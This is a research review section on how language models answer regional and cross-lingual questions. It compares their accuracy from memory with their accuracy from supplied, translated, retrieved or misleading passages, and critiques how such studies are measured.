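### Reading the same passage in another language

Da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, tested how language affects reading by changing only the language of the passage. They kept the questions and answers in English so that a model that reads Swahili well but writes it badly would not lose points.

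Such a test needs the same text in many languages, and good translations into small languages are rare. The researchers used articles from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators work from English into more than 1,000 languages and often live in or near the communities that speak them. The main test used 150 articles in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, including Swahili, Amharic, Fon and Aymara. Five models from different developers read each article in full and answered about 40 questions on it at once. The publishers had written some of the questions for readers, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rest.

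The main score was Token-F1, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. On the harder generated questions, which require inference or combining parts of the article, the models averaged 0.456 with the English article. With the article in one of the 16 other languages, they scored 0.078 lower, or about 17%. Languages with fewer digital resources tended to have larger gaps, although Swahili's was smaller than Portuguese's.

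Scores were 0.061 lower in Portuguese than in English, although Portuguese has far more digital text than most of the other languages. The average gap for the 16 languages was only 0.016 larger. One explanation is that these models read English better than any other language. Another is that the English article contains the wording of the English reference answer. A model that reads in English can copy that wording, while a model that reads in Portuguese has to translate and may choose other words that are just as correct, which token-F1 would penalise.

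Some of the results point towards this wording effect. The gap was largest on questions that require finding or reorganising facts stated in the text, where copying helps most, rather than on those that require the deepest understanding. It was also nearly twice as large, at 0.152, on the publishers' own questions, many of which concern a single paragraph.

Wording cannot explain the whole difference, because people also saw one. Da Silva and Eicher showed English speakers pairs of answers that the same model had given to the same question after reading the article in two different languages. In 61.6% of the 138 judgments that picked a winner, people preferred the answer based on the better-resourced language, compared with the roughly 50% expected if language made no difference. The raters agreed poorly when they scored single answers, so the human judgments support the direction of the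 effect but do little to establish its size.

The models may also have seen the English articles during training, which would give the English condition an unfair advantage. To check for this, the researchers included a closed-book condition and compared articles from before and after each model's training cutoff. The gap was slightly larger for the later articles, so familiarity with the English originals is unlikely to be the main cause.

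### Translating the passage first

If reading another language lowers accuracy, translating the passage into the language of the question should help. Pei and colleagues tested this by translating the Cantonese introductions in WILOVA-QA into Mandarin with Google's translation service, and they report further gains. The gains appear in the scores that compare the wording of an answer with the reference, but the LLM judge's scores show a different result.

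They also tried it on 333 questions from ECLeKTic, a dataset about Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Gemini wrote the questions from the articles, and the dataset's creators translated each question and answer into the other 11 languages. The passage is the first ten sentences of the article, so a model may have to answer a Mandarin question from a French text.

Each table cell shows the result with the original passage, then with the translated one. ROUGE-L is a word-overlap score from 0 to 100, based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order.

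| | Cantonese passages: ROUGE-L | Cantonese passages: judged right out of 294 | ECLeKTic, Mandarin questions: judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 → 47.5 | 204 → 210 | 57.4% → 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.2 → 56.5 | 250 → 244 | 72.4% → 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.8 → 55.4 | 241 → 236 | 63.7% → 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.5 → 58.0 | 259 → 254 | 72.7% → 88.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.1 → 50.7 | 260 → 251 | 76.9% → 86.8% |
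| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3 → 51.3 | 263 → 254 | 79.9% → 87.4% |

Translating the Cantonese passages raised word overlap for all six models, by up to 14 points, but five of the six answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The two measures probably disagree mainly because the Cantonese Wikipedia uses traditional Chinese characters and the reference answers use simplified ones. When asked who commands the Irish Defence Forces, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B answered "the president of Ireland" in traditional characters, as in the passage. All five characters of that phrase look different in the simplified script, so the answer has no word overlap with the reference even though the meaning is the same. After translation, a model copies simplified characters, which raises the overlap without making the answer more correct.

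The results suggest that translating Cantonese into Mandarin made no clear difference to whether these models found the answer. The models that did worse lost between five and nine correct answers out of 294, while Llama 3.1 8B gained six. Pei and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found one mistake, a rate that would mean about six wrong verdicts in 294. Translation can also damage a name or detail that the answer depends on.

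On ECLeKTic, by contrast, translation raised judged accuracy for every model, by 7 to 22 points on the Mandarin questions and 6 to 17 points on the German ones. Translation helped more here because the ECLeKTic passages come from ten languages, whereas written Cantonese shares most of its characters and much of its vocabulary with Mandarin.

Part of this gain may also come from matching the expected spelling of names rather than from better reading. ECLeKTic answers are short, averaging about eight characters in Mandarin, and many foreign names have several Chinese spellings. The judge's one mistake in the sample of 50 involved a reference answer that wrote the "Osaka" in a football club's name with a variant character, while the model used the standard one. A model that reads a foreign passage has to produce its own Chinese spelling, while a translated passage may already contain the one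 used in the reference answer.

### Is Bavarian harder to read?

Translation could also test Pei and colleagues' suspicion that models read Bavarian less well than Cantonese. They did not try it because good translation systems exist for Cantonese but not for Bavarian, and a poor translation would have introduced errors.

Several results support the suspicion that the models have trouble reading Bavarian. In the Qwen2.5 models, size made a much larger difference on the Bavarian questions than on the Cantonese ones, as one would expect if only the larger model has learned enough of the dialect to read the text. ECLeKTic allows a rough comparison with all the questions in German. Averaged over the six models, judged accuracy was 71% with a Bavarian passage, 75% with a passage in a foreign language and 86% with a passage translated into German. By this measure, the models read Bavarian no better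 than a mixture of foreign languages, although Bavarian is much closer to German.

However, the two datasets have different questions and expected answers. The German reference answers in WILOVA-QA average 84 characters, compared with 21 in ECLeKTic, so a model has more chances to leave something out on WILOVA-QA. The Bavarian and Cantonese questions also had different authors and subjects, so the lower scores on the Bavarian set are weak evidence on their own.

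A correct answer does not prove that a model understood the dialect, either. Qwen2.5-72B only had to copy the song title to explain the name Hiatamadl, and its wrong guess without the Bavarian text suggests that it did not know the word "Hiata". Asked where English-language rap was already being played in Switzerland in 1983, Llama 3.1 70B answered "Basel" from memory, but with both introductions it correctly named the radio station DRS 3. It also copied the Bavarian spelling "Radio-Senda" into its German answer. A person fluent in both varieties could test whether the models understand the dialect by translating the 94 Bavarian introductions into German by hand and giving the models both versions with the same questions.

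### Searching across languages

In the tests above, the experimenter chose the passage. A system that has to find the passage itself has the added difficulty of matching a question in one language with a document in another. This matters for regional knowledge because English evidence was rare for the MSQA questions in other languages.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, measured this obstacle with a modified version of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 difficult English questions with a fixed collection of documents. An agent, a model that can run many searches before it answers, has to find several documents and combine them. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate the documents that contain the evidence, about six per question. In the main version, all the evidence for a question is in one of 12 languages, including Chinese, French, Japanese, Yoruba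 and Zulu. English is also one of the 12, so about a twelfth of the questions keep their original evidence. Misleading documents on similar subjects stayed in English. Experts compared 200 translations in each language with the originals, and their average ratings for accuracy, fluency and completeness were above 4 out of 5 in every language.

The table shows accuracy when the agents searched with the strongest of the five search methods and when the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt.

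| | Searching, English evidence | Searching, translated evidence | All evidence supplied, English | All evidence supplied, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.9% | 11.9% | 90.4% | 77.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.1% | 15.2% | 94.7% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 38.6% | 18.0% | 93.9% | 89.2% |

Supplying all the evidence raised accuracy by 55 to 57 points when the evidence was in English and by 66 to 71 points when it was translated. Accuracy was still lower with translated evidence than with the English originals, by 5 points for Qwen3.6 and 13 for gpt-oss-20b. Translation lowered accuracy more when the agents had to search, by 21 to 23 points. It therefore hurt these agents' searching more than their reading.

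Stronger agents had the same problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best agent tested, fell from 64.7% to 42.3% when it had to search for translated evidence, and it found 54% of the evidence documents, down from 73%. Keyword search found little of the translated evidence, since English search terms rarely appear in Chinese or Zulu text. With it, gpt-oss-120b found only 8% of the evidence documents, down from 31% when they were in English.

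More reasoning effort did not make up for translated evidence. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b averaged almost 29 searches per question with translated evidence and answered 15.2% correctly. With English evidence, it reached the same accuracy at its lowest setting with about two searches per question.

Low-resource languages reduced Qwen3.6's accuracy more when it had to search for evidence than when the evidence was supplied. When it searched, it answered 18.4% of questions correctly with evidence in the better-resourced languages other than English and 10.9% with evidence in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. With all the evidence supplied, the figures were 89.7% and 87.3%. Supplying the evidence made the largest difference for Yoruba, where accuracy rose from 7% to 94%.

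The amount of digital text in a language is not the only factor, as the Japanese results show. Qwen3.6 answered only 4% of the questions with Japanese evidence when it had to search. When the evidence was in the prompt, it answered 74%, its lowest score for any language in that setting. Names may be part of the explanation. The translator was told to convert names too, so an agent has to recognise a name in Japanese script and turn it back into the English name that the answer requires. Real local documents would contain local names in their usual form, so the benchmark may overstate this difficulty for regional questions. It may also understate other difficulties, since machine-translated Yoruba could be easier for a model than text by a Yoruba writer.

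These tests, like da Silva and Eicher's, always paired English questions with foreign-language evidence, so the models might have struggled with switching between languages rather than with reading the foreign text. To find out, Lu and colleagues translated the question and instructions into the language of the evidence.

| All evidence supplied | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt, English evidence | 90.4% | 94.7% |
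| English prompt, translated evidence | 77.6% | 85.3% |
| Prompt and evidence in the same language | 71.7% | 79.9% |

Removing the switch lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 points. The models seem to follow instructions best in English, even when the text they read is in another language. This resembles the GlobalGap in Zhang and colleagues' results. Asking in the local language can help a model recall a local fact, but when the prompt contains the relevant documents, the model does not need to recall it, and the penalty for asking in a language other than English remains. However, this benchmark's questions are not regional, and the comparison covers only two models from one family.

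### The language of reasoning

Reasoning models usually think in English before they answer, even when the question and passage are in another language. Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked whether a model answers better when it reasons in the language of the documents.

The researchers needed facts that were documented in detail in German but that a model could not recall. They used *The Dark Eye*, a German tabletop role-playing game whose fictional world, Aventuria, is described in decades of sourcebooks. They chose three of these books, each about a different region, totaling 1.13 million tokens. Without the books, Qwen3-30B and a larger model from the same family both scored about 1.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The invented world is thus a clean version of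 the regional problem, in which there is plenty of text in one language but almost nothing in the model's memory.

Qwen3-30B then searched the books and answered in German. The researchers controlled the language of its reasoning by giving it an instruction and writing the first sentence of the reasoning. A larger Qwen3 model graded the answers to 585 questions that need a single passage, and three people who know the game well graded the answers to 30 harder questions that need several passages.

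| Language of reasoning | Single passage, graded by a model | Several passages, graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 3.90 | 2.78 |
| Left to the model (English) | 3.72 | 3.01 |
| German | 3.70 | 2.89 |
| English | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| French | 3.49 | 2.78 |

The model did better on the single-passage questions when it reasoned in German than in French, a statistically significant difference, although it does better in French on standard tests. Hauck and colleagues conclude that it helps to reason in the language of the documents, which is German here. But reasoning in German was no better than reasoning in English. A more cautious reading is that the model reasons best in English, its usual language, and that German documents offset some of the disadvantage of reasoning in German.

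Grades also improved when the researchers divided the books into whole sections, each with the headings above it, instead of blocks of equal size. Only the headings show, for example, that one paragraph about market stalls and taxes concerns the city of Al'Anfa. With sections, the average grade rose from 3.41 to 3.70 for reasoning in German and from 3.47 to 3.67 for forced reasoning in English. When the model chose its own language, the gain was small and not statistically significant. Local histories also often leave the place unnamed, so a search system for regional documents should keep the headings with the text.

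On the single-passage questions, the model did best without reasoning. Reasoning helps models recall facts from memory, as the WikiProfile results showed, but it may add little when the answer is in one short passage. The grader probably accounts for part of this result, because it tended to give longer answers lower grades and answers without reasoning were the shortest. When one of the researchers graded 50 answers by hand, their grades matched the grader's on 66% and were within one point on 90%, so small differences in the table mean little. On the harder questions, which people graded, answers without reasoning tied for the lowest score with those based on French reasoning, but 30 questions are too few to rank the conditions reliably.

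Some of the advantage of German over French may come from better searches rather than a better understanding of the passages. When the model reasoned in French, it sometimes also wrote its search queries in French, although all the books were in German. Hauck and colleagues did not count how often this happened.

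## Does the right passage close the gap between regions, and what does a wrong one do?

Supplying the right passage has raised accuracy in nearly every test described so far, but it might help much more with some regions than with others. Havaldar and Santus studied this with questions about public companies. They concluded that correct passages help models most in the markets where they already answer best from memory, so the gaps between markets remain, but their tables give this little support and contain signs of a fault in the test. If this conclusion held for regional knowledge in general, passages would help least with the regions where a model's answers from memory are least accurate.

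### A test on companies from 15 stock indices

Havaldar and Santus collected 2,135 companies from 15 stock indices, which range from Chile's IPSA, with 23 companies, to the American S&P 500, with 498. They took four facts from the information box on each company's Wikipedia page: its industry, founding year, headquarters and key people. They turned each fact into two multiple-choice questions with four options, one asking for the fact about a given company and the other asking which company the fact fits. The wrong options came from companies with similar Wikipedia summaries.

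Six models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions under four conditions:

- with no passage
- with a correct passage, the opening paragraph of the company's Wikipedia page
- with a misleading passage, which gives false information about the company
- with an irrelevant passage, the opening paragraph about a different company

When answering from memory, the models did better on large English-speaking markets than on smaller ones. They also did better on larger companies, but the differences between markets remained after the researchers controlled for company revenue.

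They then grouped the indices by closed-book accuracy, separately for each model and type of fact. The table shows founding-year results for each model's weakest and strongest groups. Each cell gives the midpoint of the group's closed-book range, followed by accuracy with the correct passage.

| Founding years | Weakest group | Strongest group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
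| GPT-5 nano | 54% → 58% | 95% → 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% → 21% | 76% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% → 62% | 88% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% → 25% | 35% → 36% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 fits the claim. Its gap between the weakest and strongest groups grew from 54 points to 64. But judging by the published standard error, the weakest group has fewer than 20 questions, probably the ones about Ghanaian companies. In the groups between these two, Claude gained 7 to 12 points, and it did not tend to gain more in the markets it knew better.

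The other five models gained more in their weakest group than in their strongest. This is partly a ceiling effect. GPT-5 already gave almost every founding year correctly from memory and scored 97% or more with the passage in every group, so it had almost no room to improve in the strong markets. The tables do support a weaker claim, that markets with high scores from memory also had high scores with the passage.

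### Signs of a fault in the test

Llama 3.1 8B scored between 13% and 40% on founding years with the correct passage, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had checked that the right year appeared in the passage, so the model only had to find it. The same model recovered about two thirds of its lost accuracy on the Cantonese questions in WILOVA-QA, where it had to write the answers itself. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the slightly older Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia questions that have a year as the answer. That model answered 16% correctly from memory and 97.5% with the right passage, so it is hard to see why Llama 3.1 8B would fail to find a year in a paragraph about a company.

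On the industry questions, accuracy with the correct passage was within one point of the midpoint of the closed-book range in all 53 groups, across all six models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 65% to 64% in its weakest group and stayed at 89% in its strongest. These results look even stranger than the previous ones because most opening paragraphs describe what a company does, so a correct passage should help a great deal.

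Misleading passages changed the models' answers, so the models were using the passages. A false passage changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers to between 80% and 94% of the industry questions it had answered correctly from memory. A model that follows false statements about a company's industry this readily should also benefit from true ones.

The filter that removed unsuitable questions may explain the gains on the other three types of fact. Many opening paragraphs do not contain the founding year, the headquarters or the names of executives, so Havaldar and Santus dropped questions whose answers were missing from the correct-passage condition. They did not check the industry questions because they assumed that every summary contains some information about the industry. The filter was also uneven across markets, removing 79% of the founding-year questions for Mexico but 38% for France, and every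 question about key people in Ghana.

The closed-book scores appear to include the questions that the filter removed, so the scores with and without the passage cover different questions. This could create a gain even if the passage had no effect. For example, a chief executive named in a company's opening paragraph is probably well known, so a model is more likely to recall the name without the passage.

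The next table compares the size of the filter with the average absolute difference between the two scores, calculated from the published results for all groups and models.

| Type of fact | Questions removed by the filter | Average difference between the scores with and without the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | none | 0.5 points |
| Headquarters | 30% | 2.3 points |
| Founding year | 61% | 4.4 points |
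| Key people | 86% | 15.4 points |

The scores hardly differ when the filter removes no questions, and they differ more as it removes more. This would happen if the correct-passage tables mistakenly contained answers that the models gave without the passage. Small groups also vary more by chance, which would add to the pattern. Havaldar and Santus do not report such an error, and confirming it would require the models' individual answers. Until someone repeats this part of the test, it is weak evidence about whether correct passages close regional gaps.

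Other tests suggest that the gaps can close. Supplying the passage erased Qwen2.5 72B's deficit on local Cantonese subjects, and retrieval turned Slovak from Llama 3.3 70B's worst language on CUS-QA into its best. Both tests cover fewer markets than the company study, and they don't show that gaps always close.

### Misleading and irrelevant passages

The results for wrong passages don't have the same problem, since the models' answers clearly changed. But Havaldar and Santus give two descriptions of how they made the misleading passages. In one, they took the summary of a company behind one of the wrong options and replaced its name with that of the company in the question. In their example, Apple becomes a pharmaceutical and medical technology corporation headquartered in New Brunswick, New Jersey. In the other, they changed only the relevant fact in the company's own summary, which would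 be much harder to notice.

Of the questions a model answered correctly from memory, the table shows the share it got wrong after reading the passage. Each cell gives the range across the groups of indices.

| | GPT-5, misleading | GPT-5, irrelevant | Claude Sonnet 4, misleading | Claude Sonnet 4, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year | 59–68% | 0–2% | 76–87% | 64–80% |
| Industry | 53–67% | 0–4% | 86–95% | 14–35% |
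| Headquarters | 27–62% | 0–6% | 43–89% | 27–69% |
| Key people | 32–50% | 1–20% | 15–66% | 44–75% |

Misleading passages caused GPT-5 to lose about 60% to 70% of its correct answers on founding years and Claude Sonnet 4 to lose more than three quarters. Knowing a market well did not consistently make the models less likely to be misled. GPT-5 lost about the same share of its correct founding years in every group, and Claude lost 43% of its correct headquarters answers in its weakest group and 75% in its strongest.

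Havaldar and Santus describe the effect of irrelevant passages as milder. That is true of GPT-5, which they barely affected, but not of Claude Sonnet 4 on founding years. Each irrelevant passage described a company behind one of the wrong options, so it could contain a year that was among the choices. A model that picks a matching year without checking which company the passage describes would answer wrongly.

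Guessing inflates these rates as well. A model that guesses among four options both times will, on average, get three quarters of its initially right answers wrong the second time, whatever the passage contains. Llama 3.1 8B was close to guessing on founding years, so we can conclude very little from its losses of 52% to 81% with misleading passages. GPT-5 answered nearly all the founding-year questions correctly from memory, so its results are the best evidence that false passages can displace knowledge.

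### Memory against evidence

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested how models respond when a passage contradicts their answer from memory, using 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, Olympic records, years, names and places. They altered the answer in each passage by different amounts. For example, they changed Miami slightly, to Fort Lauderdale, or absurdly, to "Miameme". When GPT-4o's answer from memory was right and the passage's was wrong, it followed the passage 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude 3 Opus.

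The models followed a false passage less often when the passage's answer was further from the truth and when they had given their own answer a higher probability. Across the six subjects, a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability made a model 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the passage. Both protections are weak for regional facts, because a model often gives its own answer about a village a low probability and may be unable to tell whether an invented place name is plausible.

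Wu and colleagues also tested a fix that takes the model's answers with and without the passage, rescales their probabilities to make them comparable, and keeps the more probable answer. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but GPT-4o then rejected correct passages about four times as often. The fix would probably work less well on regional questions, where a model's memory is less often right.

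Newer models are still easy to mislead. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions from PopQA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 98% and 99% of the time. They had answered only 62% and 52% of the questions correctly from memory, so many of the false answers did not replace a correct one.

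The models accepted the false answer less often when they had answered the question earlier in the conversation, but GPT-5.5 still accepted it 84% of the time and Claude 85%. Claude accepted it for 95% of the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 72% of those with the most.

Instructions made the largest difference. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 71% of the time. The instruction would also lead a model to ignore a correct passage about a place it doesn't know, so it is a poor default for regional questions.

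Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on exam questions about health, psychology and economics. The researchers kept only the questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then had a language model write an encyclopedia-style article supporting a wrong answer to each. When given these articles, the models adopted the wrong answer in most cases. They resisted more on FaithEval, an older test whose passages contradict common sense.

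Only about a third of the responses in this multiple-choice test mentioned a conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. In a second test of realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, the models pointed out nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A false claim about local history is likely to seem plausible, because few readers or models have enough knowledge to spot the error.

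Irrelevant text can also do harm, especially if a system tells the model to use nothing else. *In RAG We Trust?*, a 2026 test of question answering about well-known people and things, gave the model such an instruction along with three true but off-topic passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs. Without any passages, and under a different instruction, it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly.

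The harm from irrelevant text also seems to depend on how well the model can answer from memory. *URAG* (2026) describes a test that added ten random documents to the ten a search had found. Accuracy held up on a task where the language model did well by itself, but fell sharply on two others for most of the search systems. None of the tasks was regional, but the result suggests that a search returning many loosely related pages does more harm on unfamiliar subjects.

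### When the sources disagree

All of these tests assume that one answer is right and the other wrong. Sources on local history often differ, and a model may know only the version that appears most often in its training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ElephantBench, a closed-book test of 1,094 questions that each have at least two documented answers. The researchers looked for disagreements in web pages that a standard quality filter would have removed from training data, because rare facts are more likely to survive there. A web agent then searched for independent support for each answer, and people reviewed the results.

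The prompt told the models to give every value they remembered if reputable sources differed. The best of the 32 models, the open-weight Kimi K3, gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of the questions, gave only some of them to another 45.3%, and failed completely on 2.4%. Gemma 4 31B gave all the answers to only 11.9%. For the founding year of Grameen Bank, a Bangladeshi bank that makes small loans to poor people, the documented answers were 1974 and 1976. Twenty-seven models gave one of these years, and none gave both.

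Pan and colleagues also counted the documents in a public web collection that supported each answer. An increase of one standard deviation in documents supporting the less common answer was associated with a 15-point rise in the share of models that gave both answers. The same increase for the more common answer was associated with a 14-point rise in the share that gave only one, and a small fall in the share that gave both. These are only associations, since the web collection is not the models' training text. They suggest that adding more text with the national version of an event would not teach a model the local version.

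Giving both answers is not always better. News reports first said that New Zealand's marriage equality bill got 78 votes at its first reading, but the corrected figure was 80. A model that gives only 80 gets partial credit, although that is the most useful answer. But Mother Teresa was born on 26 August and baptised on 27 August, so explaining both dates is more useful than picking one. The benchmark combines simple errors with real differences in what people are counting or describing. Its 1,094 questions also come from only 402 separate disagreements, so it is effectively smaller than its question count.

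A supplied passage may not solve the problem, because it may give only one side. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, which Wallachia fought against Hungary in 1330. Only 2 of the 119 sources appeared in more than one article. A language model classified 91% of the Romanian article's citations as supporting the Romanian view. The Hungarian article cited the two sides about equally, and the English one leaned towards the Romanian side. These differences need not reflect deliberate bias, because editors naturally cite historians whose language they can read.

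*Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) examined how 20 Wikipedia editions describe the parties in 158 wars since 1900. The editions described wars similarly when their own language communities had not taken part, but differed systematically when they had. Local and national accounts may differ in the same way over events that matter to both, though the study compared language communities rather than regions within a country.

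A system can present both accounts if it has both. Creanga and colleagues gave a language model conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles on another battle, the Night Attack at Târgoviște in 1462. When they asked only for a summary, the model often chose one side's version, and a second model scored the result 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. When they told it to preserve the disagreement and attribute each claim to its source, the score was 1.00. Asking it to write as an academic historian or a diplomatic mediator worked nearly as well, with scores of 0.97 and 0.95. The experiment covers one battle, and the scoring rewarded attribution, which the best prompt had requested.

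Finding the right passage is harder than answering from it. If a system searches only in the language of the question, a Romanian and a Hungarian who each ask about the Battle of Posada in their own language may get different accounts, possibly without either answer mentioning the other.

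## How should closed-book and context-supplied results be measured and compared?

If a model gives only the Romanian account of the Battle of Posada, it may never have learned the Hungarian one, the search may have missed it, or the model may have been given both and left one out. A single accuracy score cannot separate these causes, but researchers can do so by asking the same questions under several conditions, changing one thing at a time.

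### A ladder of conditions

| Condition | What the prompt adds to the question | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | nothing | – | – |
| Answer-free text | text on the same subject without the answer | question alone | cueing, minus any distraction |
| Supplied passage | text that states the answer | answer-free text | reading |
| Retrieved text | whatever the search finds | supplied passage | loss from searching |
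| Conflicting text | text that states a wrong answer | question alone, counting only questions the model got right | resistance to error |

The context gain combines the effects of cueing and reading, and testing with answer-free text separates them. Cueing had little effect on most of the models tested on WILOVA-QA, but researchers who omit the answer-free condition have to assume that this is also true of the models they test.

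Answer-free texts also differ in how close they come to the answer, and the Mandarin introduction to Nanxi comes very close. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied this with questions about which disease a drug treats. Some pages named only the broader family of diseases, and others mentioned neither the disease nor its family. Because the pages covered different drugs, the study compared each question with its own closed-book result and averaged the changes. Three small models declined to answer 28.5 points more often with pages that mentioned neither than they did from memory. With pages that named the family, the increase was only 14.7 points, and about half of the extra answers were wrong.

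They then repeated the comparison on a single set of 130 questions, starting from pages that named the disease. In one version they deleted every sentence containing the name, and in another they replaced the name with the name of its family. The models declined 17.4 points less often when the passage gave the family name. Editing one passage this way is the cleanest method because the question and the rest of the text stay the same. For the Hiatamadl, a researcher could delete the sentence about the song and leave the rest of the Bavarian introduction unchanged.

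For retrieved text, the main choice is between fixed and live search results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) used both. In the fixed version, a model saw the same ten results for a question whatever query it wrote, and the researchers inserted the page with the answer when it was missing, which happened for 62 of 223 facts. This tests whether the model opens and reads the right page, but not whether it can write a good query. In the live version, OpenAI's Luna searched in all 1,747 runs but opened a page in only 46.4% of them. In the rest, it had only the list of results and its own memory.

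*CORTEX* (2026) lets models write their own queries but fixes the pool at 6,000 documents so that others can repeat the test. On questions that link two documents, a single search raised accuracy by between 0.3 and 37.6 points, depending on the model. Allowing repeated searches raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 24.9 points but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 13.2. Retrieval scores therefore mean little unless they are reported with the number of searches.

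Models can answer less accurately when they search a collection that lacks the answer than when they don't search at all. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on hard web-research questions after the researchers had removed every supporting document from the collection. Without tools, the models answered 26.1% of the questions correctly on average, counting a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeded. When they searched the collection, they answered 6.2% correctly. In *IRB* (2026), by contrast, models mostly kept a correct answer when the search returned the wrong documents. The results may differ because the collection in *LiveBrowseComp* still included documents chosen to mislead. Regional questions often have no answer online, so they need testing with supporting documents removed more than most questions do.

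*RAG-Stress* (2026) gives a careful procedure for testing conflicting text. The researchers edited one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then counted how often a model adopted that answer, using only questions it had answered correctly from memory. Without that restriction, a model that never knew the answer would look as if the false text had misled it. As in Jeripity Venkata's test, the instructions mattered, and models adopted the planted answer 14.0 and 9.7 points more often with a strict instruction than with a soft one on the two sets of questions.

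### Checking the questions and passages

A supplied passage has to state the answer, not just contain the same words. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) gave small models 100-word Wikipedia passages that contained the answer string. Qwen2.5 7B answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed from memory, and Pandey concludes that small models can hardly use retrieved text. But the same model answered 82% of the WILOVA-QA questions when given the Cantonese introductions. The test conditions may explain part of the gap. Pandey ran a compressed version of the model, half of the questions needed facts from more than one article, and scoring required an exact match, though looser scoring raised the 14.6% only to about 21%. Some passages may also have contained the answer only by coincidence, like the basketball report in *NanoKnow*. Without a manual check of the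 passages, it is unclear how many failures came from poor reading and how many from passages that didn't support the answer.

A filter that removes questions from only one condition can create a false gain, as seems to have happened in the company study by Havaldar and Santus.

Each question has to make sense without the passage, as Pei and colleagues required. "Who founded the festival?" is clear next to an article about one festival, but without the article a model can't tell which festival is meant. Such questions would lower the closed-book score for a reason unrelated to memory.

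Asking language models whether a question is answerable without its source is a poor substitute for asking people. In *OenoBench*, Khudov (2026) tried both on four-option questions about wine. A human reviewer could answer about 12% of a sample without the source, while a panel of three models judged about 83% answerable. Khudov split the full set by the panel's verdicts and found that models scored 32.6 points higher, on average, on the questions the panel judged answerable. This difference isn't a context gain, because the two groups contain different questions. The panel's models also came from developers whose models were in the test, so some of the gap follows from how the questions were sorted.

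A passage helps more when someone wrote the question from it, as *NanoKnow* showed with SQuAD. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) gives one reason, that such questions share an artificially large number of words with their passages. The shared words help a search system as well as a reader, since keyword search looks for matching words. *TyDi QA* (2020), a question set in several languages, avoided the problem by having people ask about things they wanted to know before anyone looked for the answer. As a result, some of its questions have no answer in the collection. CUS-QA's question writers also worked from articles they were reading, so its gains from searching are probably somewhat too high, like the gains from the passages in WILOVA-QA.

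### Scores that drift

Closed-book scores rise over time as new models train on a benchmark's questions or on its sources. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp, a test of web research, without any tools. The paper introduces 335 new questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on them from memory, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about as much effort on the new questions as on the old ones, so the new set does not seem much harder in itself.

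Regional facts are mostly old, so test designers can't rely on recent events for questions that models haven't seen. They can keep some of the questions private, as Cheng and colleagues do on the FACTS Leaderboard, or write questions from local sources that have recently been digitised. A closed-book score can rise because a model has learned more about a region, for example from the Cantonese article on Nanxi, or because it has only memorised the test's answers. The context gain shrinks in both cases, so a gain measured on a 2024 model is weak evidence of the gain for a 2026 model.

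Reference answers also go out of date. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite a study which found that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular datasets had outdated answers. This can inflate a context gain. If a town elected a new mayor last year, a model that names the new mayor from memory is marked wrong, but it is marked right when it copies the old name from the passage. ListQA avoids this by putting dates in its questions, as in "from 2000 to 2024".

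### Guesses and refusals

On a multiple-choice test, some right answers are luck. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. Its accuracy is then

acc = k + (1 − k) × c

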